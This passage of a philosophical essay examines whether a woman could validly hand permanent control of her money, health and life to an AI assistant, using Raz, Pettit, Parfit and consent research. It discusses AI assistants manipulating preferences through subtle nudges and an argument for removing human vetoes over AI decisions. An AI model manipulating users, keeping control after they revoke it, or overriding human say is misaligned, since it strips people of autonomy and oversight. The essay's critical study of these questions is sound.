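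Gradual delegation may be a more realistic danger for Ana than a single contract. She could hand over control of her money this year, her medical decisions next year and her choice of friends the year after. If each grant was irrevocable, she would end up with version D without having asked for it. An argument that rules out only total delegation would not rule out any grant before the last one.

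Nozick also has an undemanding test of voluntariness. Having only bad options does not make a choice involuntary if the limits come from nature or from other people acting within their rights. He applies this to a worker who must take a job or starve. By this test, Ana's request is voluntary even if she makes it because choosing exhausts her. It would still be voluntary if every employer in her town lawfully decided to hire only people who had signed up for D.

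Even so, Nozick's view would not oblige any company to offer her version D. He tentatively suggests that a right to enter into a relationship extends only to relationships with people who also have the right to enter into it. More simply, both parties must be willing. A consistent follower of Nozick would object to a law against D but could not object if Anthropic or OpenAI refused to provide it.

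The weak point in Nozick's position is the assumption that people's authority over themselves is a kind of property they can sell. Mill, Rousseau and Kant all deny this, and Nozick does not answer them in his remark about slavery.

### Feinberg's doubts about voluntariness

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, could not simply adopt Mill's exception because, as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he opposed laws that stop people from harming themselves when their choice is voluntary enough. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Feinberg therefore argues against recognizing slavery contracts on the ground that the seller's choice may not be voluntary. Very few people would choose slavery with a clear mind, tests of voluntariness are costly and fallible, and a mistake would be terrible, so the state may do best to treat every such contract as involuntary.

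An advantage of this reasoning is that it doesn't claim an informed adult lacks the power to give up freedom. Its weakness is that it could justify turning away someone who would have passed any test. Pope argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are actually hard paternalism. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson makes the related complaint that strict tests of voluntariness tend to conflate voluntary choice with rational choice. If officials treat Ana's request as involuntary because no sensible person would make it, they are judging the content of her choice rather than how she made it.

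The case against D also depends on how good the tests are. A company could interview Ana every week for a year, check that she understood the terms and look for pressure from her family. If such checks became cheap and reliable, Feinberg's reason for refusing everyone would weaken. It is already weaker for C, since people have ordinary reasons for wanting someone else to control their money, such as a history of debt.

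### Why Ellerman thinks the contract is impossible

Ellerman argues that a contract to give up responsibility for oneself is void because nobody can carry it out. The argument does not depend on whether the contract is bad for the person or whether their consent is genuine.

A person cannot transfer their capacity to make responsible decisions the way they can transfer a shovel, which the new owner can use without the old one. Someone who agrees to become a slave can at most obey, and obeying an order is still a decision. To uphold the contract, the law would have to treat this obedience as if the person had handed over their will. Ellerman calls this a fraud, because the law would treat a capable adult as a thing or a child while the adult remained as capable as before.

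Ellerman's main example is an employee who commits a crime on the employer's orders. If a manager tells a driver to dump chemicals in a river and the driver knowingly does it, a court will find both guilty because both chose to take part. It will not accept that the driver was merely the manager's tool. Ellerman points out that the driver is just as responsible for what he does when he delivers furniture. But when the work is legal, the law disregards this responsibility and assigns the product and the costs to the employer alone.

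Ellerman concludes from this reasoning that ordinary employment contracts are invalid too, which few people accept. He would replace them with firms whose members are the people who work there. On his view, a one-week job has the same defect as lifelong slavery, whatever it pays. A reader who thinks most jobs are legitimate has to find a flaw in the argument. One possible reply is that an employment contract settles who gives instructions and who owns the results, both of which people can agree on, without claiming to transfer the worker's responsibility. But a defender of D could likewise say that Ana would remain a responsible adult and that the contract would settle only whose decisions take effect.

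Whether the argument applies to version D depends on the kind of decision. If the assistant decides that Ana should marry Tom, she still has to turn up and say yes, so she would be deciding to obey, as Ellerman says. But the assistant can sell her shares or cancel her lease without her doing anything, so control over such things can pass to someone else. Francis Hutcheson, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher on whom Ellerman relies, counted the right to one's goods among the rights that people can transfer. This suggests that Ellerman's argument does not apply to most of version C.

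Ellerman describes an arrangement closer to C, in which an adult agrees to become the "dependent" of a guardian and can own property or make contracts only in the guardian's name. He models it on coverture, the old legal rule that placed a wife's legal identity under her husband's. He considers such a contract void even if it applies equally to men and women, because the dependent is still a capable adult. C would resemble this arrangement if Ana lost the legal power to buy or own anything herself, but not if she only lost access to certain accounts.

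Hutcheson also considered someone who defers to another person because of that person's "superior wisdom", which is Ana's reason for trusting her assistant. He thought the wiser person's opinion could then be sufficient evidence for a belief. However, this works only while Ana still considers her adviser wise. If she loses that confidence, she can't make herself believe the adviser by remembering that she once did. Unlike version D, version A allows for this change of mind.

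The employee's crime also illustrates a drawback of D. If the assistant filed a false tax return for Ana, a court could not imprison the assistant as it could the driver. The authorities would pursue the company and perhaps Ana, who had set the assistant to work. She could bear some of the blame for acts she no longer had any control over.

### Is permanent delegation to AI a form of slavery?

In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, compares dependence on AI with slavery. He worries that people will choose goals while AI systems supply all the means, until nobody can achieve anything without AI. He borrows an idea from Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel, that a master who relies on slaves for all the work is effectively enslaved to them. AI users would likewise become "enslaved masters". Recommendations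 and nudges could then shape their goals too. Green concludes that we should stop people from choosing such a future, just as we should stop someone from selling themselves into slavery.

The comparison combines two different problems, losing an ability and losing a right. A master who can't cook depends on the slave who cooks, but only the master has the right to give orders. Green mostly describes lost ability, which can happen under version A and would make a delegation permanent in practice. Mill's slave has lost the right to leave but might still be able to live alone. The case against slavery contracts therefore does not show that it is wrong to become dependent on an assistant whose authority the user can revoke.

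Green's reason for intervening also covers fewer cases than his conclusion. He says that people drifting into dependence have not given informed consent and may not realize what they are doing. That may be true of many users, but Ana has read the terms and wants the lock. Green's other comparison, of AI to a parent of adults who never grow up, fits her situation better than slavery does.

Guardianship is the closer comparison because the assistant aims to benefit Ana. It does not live off her work, and it cannot beat her or sell her. Its good intentions weaken Rousseau's complaint about a one-sided bargain and Kant's fear that a master will exhaust the servant, but they do not affect Ellerman's argument. Mill's fifth step also still holds, since even a kind guardian cannot take Ana's staying as evidence of her consent if she has no way to leave.

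Because the assistant is a machine, it is unclear who could hold Ana to her promise. People who make a contract can normally release each other from it, and Mill thinks they should always be able to when nobody else is affected. An AI assistant is not a legal person, so Ana has made her promise either to the company or only to herself. If she promised the company, a business that may change owners several times has lifelong power over her, and the assistant's loyalty is no longer enough to protect her. If she promised only herself, she could release herself whenever she liked, according to a legal maxim cited by Rousseau that promises to oneself do not bind.

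However, a machine might keep control even if the promise is invalid. A master whose slave ran away usually depended on courts, patrols or neighbors to get the slave back, so a law declaring the contract void gave the slave a way out. Similarly, courts generally refuse to force people to carry out personal service contracts. But an assistant that holds Ana's passwords could keep running her accounts without a court's help. Declaring version D void would do little for her unless the assistant also had to stop when she told it to.

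C is much less like slavery because it covers only one area of life, but a smaller grant of authority is not automatically acceptable. Ellerman shows that John Locke condemned contracts that gave a master power over a slave's life, then accepted milder contracts of self-sale under the name "drudgery". The English jurist William Blackstone similarly rejected absolute slavery but allowed "perpetual service". Both men objected to the harshest terms but accepted the permanent loss of authority.

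An allowance would make version C milder in the same way, but Ana would still have permanently lost her authority over the rest of her money.

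## What is lost when someone else always decides

Ana might say that authority over her own life is valuable only for the results it gets her, so if the assistant chooses better than she does, she loses only the right to choose worse. Philosophers who reject this reply disagree about what else she would lose. Some think certain decisions are worth making yourself, even if you make them badly. Others object to the assistant having that much power over her, even if it used the power well.

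### Raz on following a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential modern theory of legitimate authority, the "service conception", which holds that an authority is legitimate only if it serves the people who follow it. Raz revisits the theory in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

Raz's normal justification thesis supports following an authority when a person would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by relying on her own judgment. Suppose Ana wants to pay off her mortgage by fifty-five, and an AI assistant's budget would get her there more reliably than her own. She then has good reason to follow the assistant's budget. Raz thinks she should also stop reopening the question. If she reconsidered every time she saw a cheap flight, she would bring back the mistakes she was trying to avoid.

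*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) sets out two further conditions. The first requires the authority to base its instructions on reasons that already apply to the person. An assistant that moved Ana's savings to its maker's bank for a commission would fail this condition. The second, the independence condition, limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

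Kirby explains that the independence condition mainly protects autonomy. In Raz's view, people who choose their projects, commitments and relationships become "part creators of their own moral world", because some things are valuable for a person only once that person has chosen them. For example, a woman who takes up the cello gains a reason to practice that she did not have before.

Raz's theory is about commands, and an assistant that simply moves Ana's money does not command her. But his conditions are still a way to test whether she has good reason to let it decide.

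### Ana's money, health and marriage

Many of Ana's money decisions pass both tests easily. The assistant can find the savings account that pays the most interest more reliably than she can, and she has no special reason to find it herself. But her money decisions also include whether to lend her brother the deposit on an apartment and whether to leave a well-paid job and retrain as a nurse. The assistant could forecast what either would cost her, but how much her brother's comfort matters to her is partly up to her, and she settles it by lending or refusing. Version C, the permanent handover of her money, covers both kinds of decision.

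Medical decisions divide in a similar way. Few patients want to choose their own dose of anesthetic. But if Ana has cancer, she may have to choose between a harsh treatment that will probably add a year to her life and a mild one that lets her spend her remaining time at home. The assistant can estimate the odds, and it may even predict correctly which treatment she would pick. Under the independence condition, she still has a reason to pick it herself, as long as she is able to. If she is unconscious after a road accident, she no longer has that reason, and an accurate prediction of her wishes may be the best anyone can offer.

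Marriage is the clearest case for making a decision oneself. Suppose the assistant can tell that Ana would be happier with Tom than with anyone she would find unaided. It could introduce them, as parents and matchmakers do in many societies. But a marriage is valuable to two people partly because each chose the other, and the assistant cannot provide that value by choosing for them. Tom would presumably mind if he learned that Ana had married him because the assistant told her to.

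The independence condition does not specify how much worse a decision can turn out before it stops being worth making oneself. If Ana's own choices had led her into three violent relationships, she would have a strong reason to let the assistant veto a fourth. She could also object that she gets nothing out of deciding. Raz would answer that autonomy is part of a good life and that people can have reasons they do not recognize. But he expects people to create their lives only in part, so Ana could delegate a great deal and still decide enough for herself.

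The normal justification thesis does not support version D, the permanent handover of everything, even where the assistant is the better judge. Under the thesis, the assistant has authority only in areas where Ana does better by following it, and only while that remains true. Her signed consent would add little because, according to Kirby, Raz thinks consent can at most make the difference for an authority that almost qualifies without it.

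Kirby also finds that Raz's writings conflict on whether Ana must have reliable grounds for believing that the assistant qualifies. The 2006 article suggests that she must, so that following an authority remains an exercise of her own judgment. On that reading, the assistant loses its authority once she no longer has such grounds, but D would keep it in charge. Such grounds may be hard to get. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which people struggled to judge when to rely on AI advice. Some trusted it too little, and others accepted it when it was wrong.

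Raz's defense of governments that promote a true view of the good life requires the opposite reading, on which an authority can be legitimate even if its subjects do not believe in it. This reading suits D better, but it would also make it easier for an assistant to claim authority over people who never asked for its help.

### What people pay to keep a decision

If deciding has value of its own, people should be willing to pay for it. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested this with real money. In the first part of the experiment, each subject acting as a "principal" had the right to choose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more but made success more likely. The principal could keep this right or hand it to a partner whose interests partly differed from their own.

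Principals stated the minimum effort their partner would have to make for them to hand over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and handing it over should have been equally attractive to them. Each option was also a gamble with known odds and payoffs. In the second part, the experimenters presented these gambles to the same people as plain lotteries, with no decision right attached, and asked them to put a cash value on each.

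Someone who cared only about the payoffs would have valued the lottery they got by keeping control and the one they got by delegating equally. On average, the subjects valued the one from delegating about 17 percent more. At that rate, a person who valued the lottery under their own control at $100 would give up control only for a lottery worth about $117. Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the gap, because the same person valued both lotteries.

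The finding supports Raz's claim that deciding can matter apart from its results, at least to many people. But the subjects made small decisions in a laboratory, and their partners were human beings with interests of their own. People may be more or less willing to hand a decision to a machine that has no such interests. The subjects would also give up the right to decide for enough money, which suggests that they valued it but did not consider it inalienable. Ana, who finds choosing exhausting, might pay to have someone else decide.

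### Can a life of deference be autonomous?

In his 1973 article *Servility and Self-Respect*, the philosopher Thomas Hill described a woman now known as the Deferential Wife. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career, giving little weight to her own friendships. She rarely forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. She is happy and proud to serve him. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett isolates the philosophical problem by adding the unrealistic assumption that she isn't pressured by threats or a lack of better options.

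Procedural theories of autonomy can count Ana as autonomous. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that under these theories, autonomy depends on how people reflect on their values, whatever those values are. Gerald Dworkin, who wrote *Paternalism* and is one of the theories' main defenders, holds that someone who wants to live under the discipline of a monastery is not less autonomous for that reason alone. Ana's request for D could pass the same test if she thought it through and nobody manipulated her. But, as with the endorsement test in Claude's constitution, passing when she signs would not mean she would still pass years later.

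Substantive theories build some values into the definition of autonomy. On the strongest versions, nobody can autonomously prefer to be subservient, so the Deferential Wife is not autonomous, however carefully she has reflected. Garnett thinks both kinds of theory have problems. If autonomy means rule by one's own deepest self, the wife may be autonomous, because her deference may belong to that self. If it means holding the right values, its defenders have to explain why a mistake about values is a failure to govern oneself, since a person can be wrong about what matters and still run her own life.

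Marina Oshana avoids this difficulty by looking at a person's circumstances as well as her mind. She treats autonomy as a condition of a person's whole life, which requires "de facto power and authority" over the choices that significantly affect its direction. A contented slave lacks this, and so would Ana under D, even if she never regretted signing. Under version A, which covers everything but lets her stop at any time, she keeps the authority. She would also need to keep the power to use it, so a delegation that became permanent in practice would fail Oshana's test even if its terms stayed the same. The usual objection to such theories is that they seem disrespectful to people who live under severe constraints and sincerely value their way of life.

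Andrea Westlund's theory leaves more room for such people. She thinks a person can freely commit herself to a subordinate role as long as she is ready to answer to others for that commitment. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund explains that she has never been strongly tempted by the idea of a "true" self. In her view, whether a motive is a person's own depends more on whether the person is answerable for acting on it.

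Suppose Ana's sister asks why she has let a machine run her life. Under version A, Ana can defend the arrangement, and she can end it if her sister convinces her that it is a mistake. Under D, she can still discuss it, but she could not end the arrangement even if her sister convinced her. Westlund's theory does not clearly rule out D, since Ana could be fully ready to answer for having signed. A chapter called *Answerability* objects that this readiness may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy. A prisoner, for example, can give a good account of her values without having any say in how she spends the day.

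Garnett's own solution is to judge the choice separately from the life that follows. The Deferential Wife may have chosen her role autonomously, but her life in that role is less autonomous because she treats her husband's desires as weighty reasons, whatever they are. Garnett calls such lives "ghost-written". This distinction explains why Ana's request can seem both an exercise of autonomy and a loss of it.

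Garnett distinguishes this kind of deference from trust in an expert. A patient who takes pills on her doctor's advice would stop if she learned that the doctor was guessing. Ana's trust in the assistant starts out like the patient's, but only version A lets her act on losing that trust. However, Garnett describes a relation in which one person rules another. If the assistant has no desires of its own, Ana's life would not have a ghostwriter in quite the same sense, unless the company's wishes shaped its decisions.

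The dispute also depends partly on what each theory is for. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a minimal view on which a normal adult chooses autonomously if she has no serious impairment and nobody coerces her. It suggests that this view may suit debates about state interference and paternalism, though it misses much of what oppression does to people. Ana could meet this standard when she signs and still fall well short of Oshana's for the rest of her life.

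### Domination by a kind master

The Deferential Wife's husband may have no power to make her obey. Ana could be in the opposite position under D, where the assistant would still control her life even if she had stopped deferring to it years ago. Republican theories of freedom, which are unrelated to the US political party, deal with this kind of power.

Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary defender of republican political theory, thinks people are free only if nobody dominates them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he writes that one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to track the other person's interests as that person sees them, and holding it is enough for domination, even if it is never used. For example, a tenant whose landlord could evict her on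 a whim is dominated even if the landlord is fond of her and never would, and she will probably hesitate to complain about a broken boiler.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this theory to superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if computers took control, they might keep us as pets "if we're lucky". Many researchers who worry about this have studied how to make such an AI friendly. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets even if our owners were kind. He argues that even if an AI interfered only for our own good, we would not be free unless we could resist it when we disagreed. The researchers assume that a superintelligence could defeat any resistance, so we would be living at its mercy.

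Sparrow considers an AI that could never want to act against human interests. Such an AI might be compatible with freedom, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way. Making its motives permanent would also increase the risk that its idea of our interests came to differ from ours. Ana would face a similar risk if her assistant kept serving the goals she had on the day she signed.

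For one person, being able to revoke the delegation answers most of Sparrow's charge. Under version A, Ana can overrule the assistant or dismiss it, and she can turn to the courts or another company if it resists. Under version D, the assistant meets Pettit's definition even if it never makes a decision she dislikes. Her initial consent does not change this, because she cannot effectively contest its decisions now.

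But a right to revoke is a weaker answer if using it would be ruinous. Sparrow observes that many women and employees know what it is like to anticipate the wishes of someone who can make trouble for them. Most employees can resign, but that does not help much if there is no other job in town. Ana would be in a similar position if she could no longer manage without the assistant and had no alternative. An assistant much cleverer than her might also talk her out of revoking its authority every time she considered it. Sparrow's worry about superior intelligence would then apply to her even if humanity as a whole were still in control.

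Pettit suggests an "eyeball test" for domination, in which free people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Ana may not be able to apply this test literally to an assistant, but she could ask herself whether she words her requests to please it. Under version C, she might well do so when she wants money for a train ticket to her sister's.

Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pet. So Ana could concede that D would make her unfree and still argue that its benefits outweigh her loss of freedom.

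### The case for handing over to better judges

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that humanity should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous author wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organization. Its main argument is that AI systems could become much wiser and more virtuous than people, and could decide fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

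Under the proposal, people would need strong evidence before the handover that the systems were not secretly pursuing other goals. The systems would also have to be good at philosophy, have stable preferences and be willing to revise their values for good reasons. They should first prove themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would not be enough for humans to take advice and keep the final say. Almost every past society committed grave moral wrongs, and ours is unlikely to be an exception. People also tend to ignore moral advice that demands much of them, as when someone concludes that eating meat is wrong but keeps eating it. Where humans and a better judge disagreed, the judge would usually be right, so a human veto would make decisions worse. The essay compares this to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

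One objection to handing decisions to AI permanently is that humans would lose their say. Bentham's Bulldog replies in an essay that voters already hand power to elected representatives, and that democratic participation may be valuable only for the decisions it produces. Even if participation is valuable in itself, the essay argues, the stakes could outweigh it, because conscious digital minds might one day vastly outnumber humans, and people might neglect their interests as they have neglected those of animals. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that handing over power could benefit at least billions of beings for every human who lost a vote.

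Little of that last argument applies to Ana. Her decision about an operation does not affect billions of beings, so there is no comparable benefit to weigh against her loss of control. The argument is more relevant where her choices affect other people, such as her children. But a better judge would then be taking over for their sake, and that would not justify controlling the parts of her life that concern only her.

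Another of the essay's arguments applies almost unchanged to a single person. Someone about to drink a glass of poison has a reason to stop even if she does not know what is in it, because she would not want to drink it if she knew. Ana likewise has some reason to do what a wiser version of herself would want, and the assistant may be able to work out what that is. This argument, which is close to Raz's normal justification thesis, gives her a good reason to listen to the assistant, but it does not show that she should give up the ability to stop listening.

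The chess comparison works for some of Ana's decisions. Chess players know what counts as winning, and if Ana's only aim is to clear the mortgage by fifty-five, her vetoes will mostly get in the way. But when she is deciding whether to become a nurse, a veto may be how she works out what she wants. Even in chess, a hobby player who let Carlsen choose every move would win far more often but would hardly be playing, which is a loss if she wants more from the game than wins.

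Bentham's Bulldog also favors safeguards that D lacks. If the handover came early, there should ideally be a legal process for humans to take power back. The essay also suggests a compromise in which people keep control of the solar system and AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. The reason is that most people care far more about what happens close to home, which is what nearly all of Ana's decisions are about.

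## Why consent today may not cover a permanent handover

Suppose Ana accepts that she would be less free under version D, the permanent handover of every decision, and still wants it. Her consent could settle the matter if it is valid and if people have the power to give up that much freedom. She is a competent adult and nobody has pressured her, so on the day she signs, her request looks much like a patient's consent to an operation, except that an operation is over in an afternoon and D might last fifty years. She would be agreeing now to decisions she knows nothing about, on behalf of an older self who may want other things. The assistant may also have influenced what she wants by then.

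### What Ana cannot know when she signs

A patient who consents to surgery usually knows which operation she will have, who will perform it and roughly when. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that consent in medicine, research and data protection relies on limits like these and on a real way to withdraw. They find a "scope problem" when companies use people's data to train AI. A voice actor may let a company train a model on his recordings so that it can read audiobooks, but the same model could later give financial advice or deliver hate speech in his voice. The company cannot fully inform him because nobody can list everything the model might produce.

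Handing over decisions differs from handing over data but raises a similar problem, because Ana cannot list what the assistant will have to decide in twenty years. It might have to choose a treatment that does not exist yet, or decide whether she should take in a grandchild who has not been born. Even a single errand can be hard to foresee in full. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one broad task can lead to a chain of smaller actions involving several services and other AI agents, and concludes that consent to such agents cannot be static.

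Some of these actions create legal obligations. *Anumati* (2026), a paper about how agents accept the terms of the services they use, cites section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states. Under that section, a contract made by an electronic agent can bind the person it acts for, even without that person's knowledge. If the service later changes its terms and the agent carries on under the old ones, the person's legal exposure can grow without their noticing. Under version A, which Ana can end at any time, she could at least tell the assistant to stop making contracts, but she could not do so under D.

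The company can change the arrangement too. It might replace the model, double the price or sell itself to an insurer. Ana could ask for a contract that fixes the price for life, but she would probably not want one that fixed the model, because an assistant from 2026 would be a poor guide to the medicine and tax law of 2056. But if the contract lets the company update the model, she is consenting to control by systems that nobody has built yet and that she cannot test before signing.

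Ana could reply that she knows all this and accepts the risk. People who join a drug trial do not know what the drug will do to them either, and their consent can be valid if the researchers are open about what nobody knows. But trial participants have the right to withdraw. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, trace this right to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. The right matters most to people who learn something during the trial that they could not have known when they joined.

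Biobanks, which collect blood and tissue, come closer to Ana's case. They ask donors to agree to research that nobody has planned yet. Rothstein and colleagues describe a healthy 25-year-old who gives a sample and lets researchers see her present and future health records. Years later, those records may mention mental illness or domestic violence. She might refuse access if asked again, but researchers don't usually ask, and she has probably forgotten that she agreed.

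The law allows a good deal of open-ended consent. US research rules permit "broad consent" to future studies for an indefinite period, though an ethics committee usually reviews each new use. UK Biobank volunteers let researchers use their records even if the volunteers later lose mental capacity or die. European data protection law also permits broad consent, but donors must agree to particular areas of research rather than to any future study of their health data. Rothstein and colleagues want US law to go further and limit access to identifiable future records to a set period, such as five years.

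Biobanks therefore give Ana a precedent for consenting to unknown future uses with no end date. However, biobank donors can generally withdraw, and their samples can be used only for research. Version D has neither protection. Version C is permanent but covers only her money. Version B covers everything, but its one-year lock is much shorter than the five years Rothstein and colleagues would allow researchers.

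### When Ana's values change

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Derek Parfit (1973) questions whether a promise made in youth still binds the person who made it decades later. He compares a person's survival with a nation's. After the Norman Conquest, some things about England continued and others did not. Once we know which, there is no further fact about whether the old nation survived. He thinks the same is true of people, and that what matters is "connectedness", meaning direct psychological links such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. These links come in degrees, and if few remain, we may want to speak of an earlier self and a later self.

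Ana's agreement contains two promises, and Parfit's view affects them differently. She promises to accept the assistant's decisions. Parfit finds it plausible to say of such a promise, "I can only bind my present self", which suggests that Ana would not be bound at sixty if she had changed greatly. But she also receives a promise that the assistant will ignore her objections, and this one may be harder to escape.

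Parfit illustrates the second kind of promise with a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Because he fears that his ideals will fade, he makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age he asks her to consent. She may feel that the man she promised no longer exists and that this older, more cynical husband has no power to release her.

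This is probably the best philosophical support for Ana's clause. The assistant would be in the wife's position, loyal to the woman who signed. But Parfit says most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to her. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold may not count as being of sound mind, because addiction clouds his judgment. If the Russian's judgment is clear, his wife can refuse him only by regarding him as a different self from the man she made the promise to.

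The same condition causes trouble for Ana. If she is still the same person at sixty and is thinking clearly, she can release the assistant from its promise. But if she has changed so much that she counts as someone else, the younger Ana signed away control of another woman's life. The Russian gave away only land, and his older self could still choose his work, friends and opinions.

Everyone makes choices that a later self has to live with, as Ana might object, but most of these, like the kidney donor's, leave the later self in charge. The Russian's case gives some support to C because it concerns property, although it fits the savings Ana already has better than the wages an older Ana will have to earn. Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes such moral conclusions more plausible, and he allows that a later self might inherit commitments, as some people think children do from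 their parents.

Even without Parfit's theory, Ana may be unable to predict what she will care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person cannot know what it is like until she has it and it changes what she cares about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) also imagines an offer to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, including an old friend, but becoming vampires may have changed what they want, so it is unclear how far to trust their advice.

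Years without making a decision could well be transformative. If people who had lived under D for a decade all told Ana they were happy, she would have the same difficulty as the person consulting the vampires. According to Bykvist's (2015) review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul's answer is that such a choice can be rational if the person values finding out what the new life is like, whether it turns out good or bad. Ana could sign on that basis. But version A would teach her nearly everything that D would, and she could act on what she learned. The main thing A could not teach her is how it feels to be unable to stop, and B would teach her that within a year.

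It is less clear that a transformative choice makes consent invalid. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, argue that informed consent is inadequate for guiding such decisions, which patients and clinicians face together, with unequal power and expertise. A company that had watched thousands of customers change under D would have a similar advantage over Ana. Still, if nobody could validly consent to a transformative experience, no childless person could validly consent to fertility treatment. Doctors can be expected to disclose only what somebody could know. Paul's argument gives Ana a strong reason to want a way out, but it does not by itself make her consent invalid.

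### Wishes that the assistant has shaped

Under version A, Ana in effect renews her consent each day that she lets the assistant continue. This protects her only if her wish to continue is her own. Pistilli and Trevelin warn of an "autonomy trap", in which consenting can reduce a person's later autonomy in ways she could not appreciate when she consented. In one of their examples, a borrower shares her financial history with a lender. The lender's software classifies her as a risk, and she later has trouble getting credit, housing or work.

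An assistant that runs Ana's life could also change what she wants, because it would choose which news, invitations and evening courses she hears about. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen with chatbots that talk like caring friends. In "stealth influence", the chatbot says nothing false but presents one option more warmly, or mentions it repeatedly, until the user believes the choice is her own. In "substitution", the user gradually stops working out her own reasons and consulting people who might disagree with her.

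Such a user may be completely satisfied, so Xu and colleagues conclude that "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy. They would examine how she reached her decision by asking whether she had real alternatives, whether the reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed.

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) calls an advanced form of this dependence "preference inversion". The term applies only to someone who wants to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it to the required standard and denies or plays down the loss. A man who knows he can't do his own taxes and would rather pay for help does not meet the third condition, and the paper calls his choice rational delegation. Preference inversion is a theoretical category, and its definition does not establish how many users fall into it.

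*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that an AI delegate may act on a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing her capacity to revise it. This can happen even if the delegate has no goals of its own. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to pay off her mortgage by the time she is fifty-five. To save money, it declines so many dinners and weekends away that she loses her friends. The mortgage is paid off on time, but she no longer has the friends who might have led her to reconsider the goal.

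*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes an early attempt to simulate this process. In the first simulation, a person chooses at random among four actions. The first always gives 1 point, and the others give 4, 10 or 100 points with chances of 25, 10 and 1 percent, so all four average 1 point. An AI system observes 10,000 choices and estimates the value of each action from recent results. Runs of luck made some actions look better than others, so the system ranked the 10-point action first 31 percent of the time and the 100-point action first 18 percent of the time.

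The researchers then let the person's own valuation of each action drift at random, as if through ordinary contact with the world. After 10,000 steps, the person still used all four actions. Next they added an AI system that recommended the action it rated most valuable and slightly raised the value the person placed on that action. This influence was only 1/200 the size of the random ones, but by the end the person chose the same action almost every time.

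Such a small nudge can matter partly because nudges in the same direction add up, while random pushes mostly cancel out. If 10,000 pushes of equal size are each as likely to go up as down, they typically leave a net shift of about 100 pushes. The same number of nudges, each 1/200 the size but all in one direction, add up to the equivalent of 50 pushes. The system's influence also reinforced itself, because each nudge made the system more likely to recommend the same action again.

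The simulated person also collected more reward than without the AI system, because the system had raised the value of the one action left, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed a problem. Giving the AI system only the person's original values reduced the loss of options but did not prevent it. The researchers preserved the options better by putting a hard limit on how far the system could change their value.

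Mitelut and colleagues call this a toy example. They assumed that recommendations change what the person values, and they tested no human beings. The simulated person also had no friends to offer a different opinion and never got bored. But the simulation does show that a truthful system with no hidden goals could narrow someone's wishes if its influence were steady enough, so the result applies to Ana's assistant even if the assistant is faithful.

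But influence alone cannot invalidate consent, or nobody's consent would be valid. Parents and friends shape what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that systems that structure interaction are never neutral and that some attempts to change preferences, such as public health campaigns against smoking, are legitimate. And if the company treated Ana's contentment as proof that the assistant had manipulated her, nothing she said could count in favor of the arrangement. Xu and colleagues warn that once a system labels users as vulnerable, the label can justify overriding their own account of what they need.

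The problem of influence also weakens the case for revocability. A company that earns a monthly fee from Ana has a reason to keep her from wanting to leave version A. Under D it would have less reason, because she could not leave even if she wanted to. But a locked-in customer is easy to neglect, and the cheapest way to satisfy her may be to lower her expectations.

### Sterilization and other choices that last

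A surgeon does not wrong a woman by sterilizing her at her request, even though the procedure is permanent and she may feel differently in ten years. About a fifth of women sterilized at thirty or younger later regret it. Their regret does not show that their consent was invalid, since a person can understand a risk, take it and be unlucky. If a change in values does not void consent to sterilization, it is not obvious why it should void Ana's consent to a permanent handover.

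One reply is that sterilization is a single known act, while version D is an open-ended series of unknown ones. The surgeon can describe the operation beforehand, and the patient's consent only has to cover that operation. Ana's consent would have to cover decades of new acts, probably including some that she would have refused if anyone had described them to her.

This reply is right about D but needs qualifying. Having a child is also irreversible and starts an open-ended series of unknown events, yet people validly choose it all the time. But parents keep the authority to respond to those events, which Ana would give up under D.

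Biobank donors raise another difficulty, because they let other people choose which studies use their samples. Most can withdraw, but Rothstein and colleagues note that this right may be limited once researchers have irreversibly removed the details that identify a donor. Such a donor may have permanently consented to studies that nobody has thought of yet. That seems tolerable mainly because a study that cannot identify her can do her little harm.

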